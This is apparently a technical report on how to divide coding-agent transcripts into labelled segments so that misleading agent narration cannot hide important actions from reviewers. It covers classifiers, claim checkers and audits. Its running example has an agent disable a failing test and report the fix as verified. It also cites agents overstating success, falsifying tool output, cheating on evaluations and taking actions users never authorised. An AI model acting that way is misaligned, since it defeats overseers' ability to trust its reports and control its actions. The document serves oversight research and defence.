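Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise the number above about 2.6 (1/0.391). On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel only 77.7%.

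The results in *SynthAVE* are more favourable to panels. Panels of three judges from different model families were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for panels that used one family with three prompts. All 21 judges together reached 95.2%. The best single judge scored 92.1%, though, so a typical panel of three was no better than a well-chosen model. A small panel makes most sense when the developer doesn't know which model judges transcripts most accurately.

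Votes are also harder to combine when the output is a list of segments, because two models may draw different boundaries and describe the same steps in different words. A reviewer could instead look at the steps on which the panel's models disagree. In Kohli's main test, 37% of the panel's answers were wrong when the judges disagreed, and 9% were wrong when all nine agreed. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, an expert who checked 100 unanimous answers found no errors. Agreement that a segment is harmless would therefore be some reason to trust that label, but a reviewer should still inspect a few of the segments on which every model agrees.

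To choose the members, Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared errors on a small set of items with trusted answers. For segmenters, people could label the important steps in a sample of runs and look for a second model that catches the steps the first one misses. This takes staff time, but it checks directly whether two models make the same errors instead of guessing from their model families.

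A program can remove model names and the agent's system prompt before the segmenter reads the transcript. This takes little effort and hides the most explicit cues of authorship, so it is a sensible precaution against coordination. It probably does less to reduce favouritism. In the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, stating the author had little effect, although Żatuchin cites another study in which the label "self" alone changed scores.

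Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Mirror* that a model can favor its own writing even when it isn't told who wrote it. They had Llama 3.1 8B choose between its own summary of a news article and one by GPT-3.5. They called a choice of its own summary unjustified if most of three judge models from other families preferred the other one. This controls for quality imperfectly, because judges from different families also share errors. Some unjustified choices remained when the prompt hid who had written each summary, and a warning about the bias corrected none of them. Editing the model's internal activity corrected up to 97%, but it also overturned many justified choices. Both summarizers are old by now, and newer models may respond better to a warning.

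Rewriting the text hides more. Żatuchin's review mentions a study in which putting both answers into the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. But another model would have to rewrite the transcript, and it might drop the sentence a reviewer needs, such as the agent's admission that it disabled a test because the test was failing.

Self-attribution bias is simpler to fix, even if the segmenter and the agent are the same model. The developer can start a new conversation and supply the transcript as user input, which Khullar and colleagues say makes these failures relatively easy to avoid. But the developer then can't reuse the processing the agent has already done, and must pay for a model to reread the whole transcript, even if it is a million tokens long.

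## Building segments from recorded actions instead of the agent's words

Segmenting the transcript in a new conversation keeps a model from treating the agent's actions as its own, but the transcript still contains everything the agent wrote, which can mislead the model. Removing that text from the segmenter's input is a stronger defence.

If the segmenter receives only the action $a_t$ from each step, without the reasoning or the observation, its output is

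$$S(T) = f(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_N)$$

A paired test that rewrites only the agent's reasoning leaves every recorded action $a_t$ unchanged, so the segmenter $f$ gets identical input both times. If $f$ is a fixed set of rules, its output is identical too. If $f$ is a language model, any difference is ordinary variation between runs.

The guarantee doesn't cover misleading text inside an action, such as a code comment. It also doesn't ensure accurate labels, because a segmenter with too little information may miss the disabled test in both versions.

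### Rules without a language model

The strictest designs don't use a language model. *AgentLens*, from May 2026, scores how coding agents work. It first labels every step by rule. A program turns each tool call and its response into a state that records the tool, the target file, the lines affected, a hash of the content (a short code that changes if the content does) and the step's position in the run. The rules then assign each state to exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning steps).

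The tool's name is often not enough to choose a stage. An agent that reads a file before making any changes is exploring, but one that reads a file it has just edited is probably checking the edit. Most terminal commands go through a single tool, and labels based on the tool alone put 70% to 80% of states in one category.

*AgentLens* therefore applies seven rules in order of priority. Four depend only on the type of tool. For example, search tools count as exploration and edits to source files as implementation. The other three can also depend on whether the agent has edited any source file yet, whether the target is a test file, and whether the agent has changed that file before. For terminal commands, the program looks for known patterns, so a command that runs tests counts as verification, while a text search counts as exploration even after an edit. One can then build segments by starting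 a new one whenever the stage changes.

To check the labels, the researchers had five software engineers and two language models label 200 states. The annotators' agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.933, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The rules matched the annotators' consensus on 93.8% of the 192 states that had one.

| Stage | States in the sample | Share the rules found | Share of the rules' labels that were right |
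|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 108 | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Implementation | 8 | 100% | 88.9% |
| Verification | 55 | 98.2% | 85.7% |
| Orchestration | 21 | 85.7% | 100% |

These figures imply that the rules labelled 63 states as verification and were wrong about 9 of them, so the errors mostly exaggerated how much the agent had checked its work. The paper's text describes the main disagreements as checks that the rules mistook for exploration, but that doesn't fit its figures. The sample contains only 8 implementation states, too few to show how well the rules handle edits.

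Such rules can show what an agent did not do. *AgentLens* found 19 successful runs in which the agent produced a fix within eight steps and never verified it, 17 of them by Claude Opus 4.6. A progress note claiming the fix had been checked would not have changed this result.

### What the rules give for the date parser run

In the date parser run, the rules would label steps 1–4 exploration, step 5 implementation, and steps 6 and 8 verification. Step 7 edits a test file, and a developer could reasonably assign such edits to either implementation or verification. The table shows both options, treating steps 9–12 as one segment for simplicity.

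| Stage for edits to test files | Segments before the final one |
|---|---|
| Implementation | 1–4 exploration, 5 implementation, 6 verification, 7 implementation, 8 verification |
| Verification | 1–4 exploration, 5 implementation, 6–8 verification |

If test edits count as implementation, step 7 gets its own segment no matter what the agent wrote in its note. But it has the same label as the parser edit at step 5, so the reviewer sees an edit, a test, another edit and another test, as in an ordinary repair. If test edits count as verification, the result is worse, because step 7 appears as part of verification even though it removed a check.

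The first option has boundaries after steps 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so its precision is 3/5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.75. The misled segmenter had a higher F1, 0.8, even though it hid the disabled test inside the repair.

More detailed rules can produce more useful labels. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, parsed 143,209 coding runs without reading the agents' reasoning. Their program records the type of operation, whether the target is a test file, and whether the agent created, edited or deleted something. It would label step 7 "edit test file", which gives a reviewer some reason to look, but it would give the same label to an agent that adds a useful new check to an existing test file. It would also record that the tests passed in step 8, but not that the agent had disabled the test that failed.

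Badertdinov and Golubev tested the program on 500 actions, accepting a reference label only if at least five of six language models agreed on it. The program matched the reference for 82.4% of operations, 77.0% of file roles and 68.8% of change types. The sample deliberately included rare and ambiguous commands, so accuracy on typical runs may be higher. However, no person checked the reference labels, and the program was least accurate on file roles and change types, the two fields that would be most informative about step 7.

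Accuracy also depends on how agents make their edits. With a generic harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), GPT-5.6 Sol made 72.1% of its recognised edits through short Python scripts inside shell commands. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was 0.3%. When an agent edits this way, the tool's name shows only that a command ran, so the rules have to interpret the script.

Developers can make the log easier to parse by providing dedicated editing tools. Claude Opus 4.7 used such tools for 92.4% of its edits in Claude Code, compared with 37.0% in the generic harness. The benefit varies by model, since GPT-5.5 used them for only 30.9% of its edits in Codex. Rules written for one harness may need changes for another, and the results in *AgentLens* all come from one harness, OpenHands.

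Rules of this kind cannot detect a change that exists only in the agent's plans, which is probably why cutting the transcript after each test did no better than chance in Wei's runs.

### A language model with restricted input

A language model can recognise that an edit disables a test even if nobody wrote a rule for it, but the developer has to decide how much of the transcript the model should read. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, is a well-documented example of restricting what the model reads. A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions before they run, so users don't have to approve every one. The classifier judges single actions and does not divide runs into segments.

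Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removed the agent's prose, the descriptions it attached to its calls, and all tool outputs.

Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. The classifier was meant to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Removing the tool outputs protects against prompt injection.

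Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs these outputs. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address. If the agent tries, the classifier can block the attempt without knowing about the file, because the user never asked the agent to send the passwords.

Anthropic also tested a version of the classifier that received the agent's messages and the tool outputs as well. It performed worse on a set of overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that shorter transcripts are easier to read and leave less room for the agent's framing. The post doesn't give the size of the drop, and the test doesn't show which kind of text caused it, because it added both at once. A version that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that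 users had plainly requested.

This seems to conflict with Xu and Gao's finding that judges did much worse without the agent's reasoning. But their judges had to find an error that was often in the reasoning, while Anthropic's classifier has to assess whether an action is acceptable. A segmenter does some of both. It can usually identify what the agent did from the action, but may need the reasoning to identify why.

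### Auto mode's error rates

The original system missed about 9 of 52 real overeager actions (17%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Because the sample included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger. For example, it recognised a force-push, which can overwrite a shared project's history, but wrongly treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for it. This is encouraging for segmentation, because a segmenter has to report the force-push but not decide whether the user consented to it.

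Some of the classifier's instructions would also suit a segmenter. The classifier must consider what an action would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must evaluate the script's contents. It must also treat a chain of commands as a single action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports several newer tests. In one, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and the researchers replaced one approval request with a dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous, so the 11% that auto mode missed is not comparable with the earlier 17%.

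The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who reads many routine segment labels in a row may similarly become less attentive.

Another test is more informative about restricted input. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if it knew too little about the user's environment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding runs. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement may come from new rules about handling data, but the result suggests that facts gathered by software can replace some of the information a model misses when it doesn't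 read tool outputs.

The August post also reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the effect of restricting input, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without auto mode.

### What a segmenter could copy from auto mode

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's input. According to its current documentation, *permission modes*, the classifier still gets no tool results and no longer gets read-only calls, such as file reads and searches. It does get CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. These details apply to requests that Claude Code sends directly, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry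 out the review.

A segmenter has to account for every step, so it can't leave out read-only calls. Without them, it would have nothing to base its description of steps 1–4 on in the date parser run. Removing tool outputs is also a bigger problem for a segmenter than for the classifier. The classifier decides before an action runs, when there is no result yet, but a segmenter would lose results such as the test failure at step 6.

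Auto mode would probably not have stopped the agent at step 7 either. It normally approves edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. One of its default rules blocks the agent from disabling security tests, such as those for access control, but that rule wouldn't cover a date parser test. A reviewer may still need to know about an action that rules like these allow.

### Fixed boundaries with labels that name their sources

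A less restrictive design lets a model read the agent's words but doesn't let those words move a boundary. No published segmenter appears to work this way, although most of the parts exist. It could have four stages:

1. A program records basic facts about each step, such as which files changed, whether the command succeeded and how many tests passed, failed or were skipped.
2. Rules set the boundaries from these facts. Alternatively, a model sets them after reading only the user's messages and the tool calls.
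3. A model writes a label for each segment without being able to change where it starts or ends.
4. The system tags each statement in the label with its source.

For steps 7–8 of the date parser run, the reviewer might see the following.

| Statement | Source | Extracted by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited a test file | Tool call, step 7 | Program |
| The edit disables one test | Tool call, step 7 | Model |
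| That test had failed | Test output, step 6 | Program |
| The other tests passed | Test output, step 8 | Program |
| The test was out of date | Agent's note, step 7 | Model |

A misleading note could still change the last line, but it could not remove the first four or merge steps 7–8 into the parser repair. The reviewer can also see that only the agent's note supports the claim that the test was out of date.

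If one model reads everything and chooses the tags, it might attribute the agent's claim to a tool output. It is safer to use separate model calls, one that receives only the tool calls and describes what the agent did, and another that receives only the narration and summarises the agent's reasons. The program can then tag each statement by the input it came from, without relying on the model's attribution.

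Claude Code already has a simple kind of source tag. A developer's program can attach a note to the result of a tool call, and the classifier reads the note as context from the application. The classifier can therefore use a fact about the result without reading the result.

This approach could produce too many segments. An agent that alternates between editing and testing 100 times would produce 200 segments if every change of stage created a boundary. A program could merge such cycles but keep certain actions in their own segments, such as edits to tests, deletions and changes to permissions. Auto mode's default block rules would be a good starting point for the list of these actions. Many of these separate segments would be harmless, because agents often edit tests for good reasons.

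### What restricted input loses

Segments built from recorded actions mainly leave out the purpose of each action. This matters most for web agents, whose clicks are hard to interpret without an explanation. Including the agent's stated reason helps in these cases, as long as the label attributes it to the agent. It is unknown how much reviewers would discount a reason labeled this way.

Restricting the classifier's input can also hide where a value came from. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to cancel a job on a computing cluster. Claude searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. If a tool call refers to "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a search result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation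 in return for protection against prompt injection.

A segmenter could recover some of this information without reading the tool outputs if a program searched them for "abc123" and reported the first step where it appears. In the date parser run, the same method could link the test the agent disabled at step 7 to the failure at step 6. Such a search would show where the agent could have found a value, but not whether it was the right one or whether an attacker had planted it.

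User messages can be misleading too. When a main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, its instruction appears in the sub-agent's transcript as a message from the user. Anthropic notes that this makes every task look fully authorised, so the classifier also checks the instruction when the main agent delegates the work. A segmenter should tag such a message as the main agent's words, since the main agent may have misstated what the user wanted.

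Input restricted to recorded actions still includes the comments, names and commit messages inside tool calls. A program can tag many of the comments as the agent's words instead of deleting them, and can tag the commit messages too, because both appear in predictable places. Names are harder to tag because the computer needs them to carry out the action. Names also affect rules, which often classify a file as a test by its name or location.

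If segment labels influence training, an agent whose segments are built only from recorded actions gains nothing from writing flattering notes, but it could still learn to prefer commands that the rules classify as routine. Flattering notes are probably easier to learn, because the agent can write anything in a note but needs its commands to accomplish the task.

All of these designs also depend on an accurate record of actions. METR found that agents sometimes falsify tool output, and a false test result would mislead a program as well as a model. Claude Code's default rules block the agent from writing to its own session transcripts. A developer can go further by using a separate system, which the agent cannot access, to record each call and its result.

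## Checking labels against the record and testing the segmenter

A segmenter often needs the agent's words to work out what a step was for, so many developers will let it read them. Those developers can check each label against the recorded actions and results before a reviewer relies on it. These checks are useful even if nobody suspects deception, because agents often misreport ordinary work.

### How often work reports are wrong

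For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records up to that point. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and 100 of those reports had two or more such claims.

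The 37.24% includes claims that may be true but go beyond the evidence, and the study did not try to establish what the agents intended, so the figure is not a rate of lying. SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, so the rate could differ in private company code.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate sample of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Some claims fit more than one category, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

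| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reports "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presents a guess as the established cause of missing sound |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent calls a new release healthy because of a check on the old one |

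This sample favours errors that users noticed, so overstated success may be less dominant among errors in general.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it reported "Done". Another agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked, 236. That line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found any problems. A segment label can also mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole label would not be very informative.

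### A detector that compares claims with earlier records

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the relevant part of the preceding transcript, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the records, and returns a judgment with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions are based on the four categories above. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same material but only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

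The comparison covered 2,356 claims. The counts in the table follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, was 12.64 percentage points higher than the baseline's, with a 95% interval from 9.71 to 15.49. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this claim, but the baseline did not. FaithDetector was too strict in another case, where it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked that it was there.

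FaithDetector is a language model that reads the same transcript a segmenter would, including the agent's narration, so text that misleads one may also mislead the other. The experiment used naturally occurring reports and did not test text written to deceive the detector. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with FaithDetector and that some claims were never extracted for annotation, so its true detection rate could be lower.

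### Checking a label claim by claim

A verifier can reduce its reliance on the agent's account by limiting what the model sees during each check. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a system called Sauron that judges whether an agent's run meets a list of requirements. One model searches for evidence and proposes claims in the form

$$a=(x,t,\ell)$$

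where $x$ is the claim, $t$ is its type and $\ell$ is the location of the evidence. A program fetches the material at $\ell$ and rejects the claim if it can't find it. Ordinary code checks exact claims, such as the order of two events. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited material. It doesn't see the reasoning of the model that proposed the claim.

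A developer could adapt this design to check segment labels:

1. The segmenter splits its label into separate claims.
2. It gives the numbers of the steps that support each claim.
3. A program confirms what it can, such as which files changed and how many tests passed.
4. A separate model call compares each remaining claim with the cited steps.
5. The reviewer sees the result for each claim, including any that lack support.

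For the misleading label "fix parser and verify", the result might look like this.

| Claim | Steps cited | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the parser | 5 | Program | Confirmed |
| The agent ran tests after the edit | 6, 8 | Program | Confirmed, with one failure at step 6 and one skipped test at step 8 |
| The parser now works | 6, 8 | Model | Unsupported, because the failing test did not run again |

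The system should keep the unsupported claim visible. Deleting it would leave the label "edit parser and run tests", which looks even more routine. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a method for checking evaluations of agents, also aims to prevent missing evidence from leading to a positive conclusion. It withholds a conclusion when the necessary records are unavailable.

Citing a step number doesn't guarantee good evidence. If the agent writes in a note at step 7 that the parser works, a model that reads only that note could reasonably decide that the claim is supported. The program should therefore accept only tool calls and tool outputs as evidence of actions and results, and accept the agent's notes only as evidence of its reasons. Sauron's instructions include a similar rule that the agent's own claim is never enough to show that it did something.

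Claims that something is true of all cases or none need more evidence. To confirm that an agent never used a tool, Sauron searches every recorded call, because a search of only part of the transcript could miss one. A label such as "all tests pass" would need evidence covering every test, including any the agent disabled.

A label can also pass every check but leave out the important action. For example, the label "Edit parser and run tests" is true of steps 5–8. To catch omissions, the program can list the steps that no claim cites, such as step 7 in the table above. The segmenter could get around this check by citing whole ranges of steps, so the program should require a separate claim for each test edit, deletion or permission change.

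### How well claim checks work

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal assistant runs that people had judged against 2,586 requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron identified unmet requirements with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best alternative. The researchers then built 637 pairs of runs, with a fault inserted in one run of each pair. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other verifiers that received the full transcript detected 84% and 74% of the faults, with false alarm rates of 13% and 7%, so access to the full transcript did not guarantee accurate verification.

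Removing the transcript lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, and removing the separate model call for interpretive claims lowered it by 0.03. Replacing the code checks with a model made almost no difference, though exact claims were fairly rare in that test. Code checks still have the advantage that the agent's narration can't influence them.

Sauron did less well when it had to find errors that nobody had described in advance. On TRAIL, a benchmark of real agent errors, it located 73% of the errors in general assistant tasks but only 43% in coding tasks. It correctly identified both the location and type for only 10% of the coding errors. These results suggest that checking a stated claim is much easier than noticing what a label leaves out.

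The 637 pairs included simulated attempts to cheat, but none came from an agent trained to exploit Sauron. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway the verifier could still mislead its model-based checks. The runs in their own two test sets all came from a single agent, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Comparing labels with and without the narration

Another way to look for misleading narration is to segment each run twice, once from the full transcript and once from a copy without the agent's reasoning, progress notes and final report. Where the two results differ, the narration may be the cause, and the system would send those steps to a person. This check is a proposal, and there appears to be no published test of it on a segmenter.

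A program can list every gap between steps where only one version has a boundary. In the date parser run, the misled segmenter places boundaries after steps 4 and 8. If it also placed one after step 6 when run without the narration, the program would send steps 5–8 to a reviewer.

Labels are harder to compare because two accurate descriptions can use different words. The developer could also have the segmenter answer a few fixed questions about each important step, such as whether the agent changed a test or deleted a file. A program could then compare the answers directly. The reviewer should still see both labels, since the fixed questions won't cover everything.

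Some disagreements will be due to chance. If 5% of segments differ by chance, a transcript with 200 segments would produce about 10 such disagreements. The developer can run the segmenter twice on each version and keep only the differences that recur, but this takes four passes instead of two.

A disagreement doesn't show which label is right. The narration may correctly explain an otherwise unclear click, or reveal a problem that the actions don't show, such as when the agent admits it guessed a number. The system should therefore send disagreements to a person even when the label based on the full transcript is the more alarming one.

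The segmenter's results for the two versions can also agree and both be wrong, because the versions contain the same comments, commit messages and tool outputs, and the segmenter misses the same things each time. Using a model from another family to segment one version might help, but differences between the models would then cause some of the disagreements.

Asking the agent whether it did anything suspicious is not a good substitute for checking the record. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this after agents attempted to cheat on hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. In such cases the narration contains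 nothing false to remove, and the label depends on whether the segmenter understands the action.

### How evaluators validate transcript readers

A developer needs to know how often a segmenter and its checks fail. The most complete published guidance is by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They work at AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other organisations. They use the word "scanner" for any automated method that looks for patterns in transcripts, and their seven steps are:

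1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the transcripts.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the original question into specific signals.
5. Build the scanner.
6. Validate it against human labels.
7. Use the results.

The validation sample should include every category the scanner can assign, along with successful runs, failed runs and uncertain cases. If the scanner reports only what it flags, people also need to read some of what it did not flag to measure how much it misses. Ideally, they label the sample without seeing the scanner's answers. One careful person may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a command succeeded, but subjective questions need several people. Segmentation involves both kinds of question, since whether a test file changed is objective but the best place for a boundary is partly a matter of judgment.

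Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with a scanner that detects when agents refuse to do hacking tasks. On 400 samples, it detected refusals with an F1 of 0.998 and chose the correct one of four categories 99.0% of the time. The review also revealed that some agents gave up after claiming that a task was impossible. The researchers changed the definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases, then reran the scanner on the validation set.

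Segmenters will probably not reach 99%, because a segment's purpose is harder to recognise than a refusal. A developer who has used a sample to revise the instructions should also measure the final error rate on fresh transcripts, because the revised instructions may fit that sample unusually well.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI built a tool to find cheating. CAISI started with models that flagged too much and had people remove the false alarms, because it considered missing a whole type of behaviour worse. The models returned message numbers so that people could find the passages quickly, and CAISI stored the human labels for later validation. Telling the models how a task was supposed to be solved made them much more reliable. For a segmenter, the equivalent information might include the project's rules on when an agent can disable a test.

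AISI revised the monitor it used in its cheating study several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated the monitor's miss rate using examples of cheating that people had found by hand. This method can make a monitor look better than it is, because the cases people found may be easier to detect than those they missed. AISI therefore treats its results as lower bounds on how often models attempted to cheat.

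A person can also check every result, though this takes more work. For *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search computer systems for vulnerabilities, two model judges evaluated 450 reports without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 416, and another judge decided the other 34. A human expert then checked all 450. Checking everything by hand is practical for a test set but not for every run an agent completes.

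Dubois and colleagues list how large a validation sample should be as an open question, but statistics gives a rough minimum. If a segmenter correctly labels all $n$ important steps in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about $3/n$, or 5% for 60 steps and 1% for 300. Only important steps count toward $n$, because labeling 1,000 routine segments correctly would be little evidence of how the segmenter labels a disabled test. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the validation whenever the scanner's model changes.

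### A paired test programme for a segmenter

A developer also needs paired tests, because validation on ordinary transcripts doesn't show how a segmenter responds to misleading text. The developer can start with finished runs for which people have agreed on the important steps and labels, then prepare several versions of each run's narration.

| Version | Narration | What the label should do |
|---|---|---|
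| Honest | Accurately describes the important action | Report the action |
| Mistaken | Contains an error of a kind that agents make by accident | Report the action without repeating the error as fact |
| Misleading | Makes the important action seem routine | Report the action |
| Silent | Absent | Report the action, perhaps without its purpose |

A developer should base the mistaken versions on errors in real work reports, and can use the four categories from Yang and colleagues to cover different kinds. Accidental errors can occur anywhere in a run, while the misleading text targets the important step. If only the misleading versions change the labels, the segmenter probably handles ordinary mistakes but not targeted text.

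Yang and colleagues propose, but have not run, a related test in which the work stays the same and the report of it is overstated, faithful or too cautious. The cautious version would be useful to add here because a segmenter might give alarming labels to an agent that is only being open about its doubts.

The programme also needs pairs in which the action changes and the narration stays the same. For example, the agent could disable a test in one version of step 7 and correct a spelling mistake in the test file in the other. The labels for the two versions should differ. Without such pairs, a segmenter that gave every segment an alarming label would have a flip rate of 0 and appear robust.

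Sanayei and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate. One verifier that read only the agent's final response flagged 51% of the faulty runs but also 68% of the clean ones, for a score of −0.17.

The developer should record the flip rate, the background rate, any boundary changes and whether each label became less informative. The developer should change comments, commit messages and tool outputs in separate tests, because a defence against one may not work against another. Warnings in the segmenter's prompt can be tested the same way.

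Small test sets give imprecise results. If 25 of 100 correct labels flip, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points. Comparing two segmenters with similar flip rates would take several hundred pairs. The developer should also finish the prompts before the final test, as Sanayei and colleagues did after using 50 separate runs for development.

Some tests should also let an automated attacker revise its text after seeing the labels, under controlled conditions, because tests with fixed text underestimate the risk from attackers that adapt. The developer should repeat all the tests whenever the segmenter or the agent changes, since a new agent may describe its work differently.

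### Audits that ignore the labels

Even a well-tested segmenter will sometimes hide an important step, and a reviewer who uses the labels to decide what to read is unlikely to find it. Label-independent audits avoid this problem because people read parts of transcripts chosen without regard to the labels.

In the date parser example, the assumed chance that a reviewer opens the segment labelled "fix parser and verify" was 0.2. Suppose an auditor also reads each segment with probability 0.1, whatever its label. The chance that someone sees step 7 is then

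$$1-(1-0.2)(1-0.1)=0.28$$

This is a small improvement for one run, but audits are better at revealing a habit. If an agent disables a failing test in each of 40 similar runs and the segmenter hides every case, an auditor who reads a random 10% of the segments will see four of them on average. The chance of seeing at least one is $1-0.9^{40}$, or about 98.5%. Random reading can easily miss behaviour that occurs only once or twice, and CAISI warns that spot-checking may not catch infrequent cheating.

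Auditors can improve their chances by using the recorded actions to choose which steps to read. If they read half of all edits to test files, the chance that someone sees step 7 rises to $1-0.8\times0.5=0.6$. The selection still doesn't depend on the labels, because a program finds the edits in the log. Auditors should also read a smaller random share of all other steps, because the program may miss some edits and nobody can list every action that might matter.

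It is safer for auditors to pick step numbers at random and read a few steps on either side than to pick one segment from each run. If they pick by segment, a segmenter that merges or splits segments changes the chance that they read a given step. They should pick the step numbers after the run has ended, so that the agent can't predict which steps they will read.

Auditors should describe what happened in each step before they see the segmenter's label. They can then compare the two to estimate how often labels mislead in actual use. For example, if 6 of 300 randomly chosen steps have misleading labels, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. If auditors chose some steps because of a recorded action, they should count those steps separately or give them less weight so they don't distort the estimate for the whole run.
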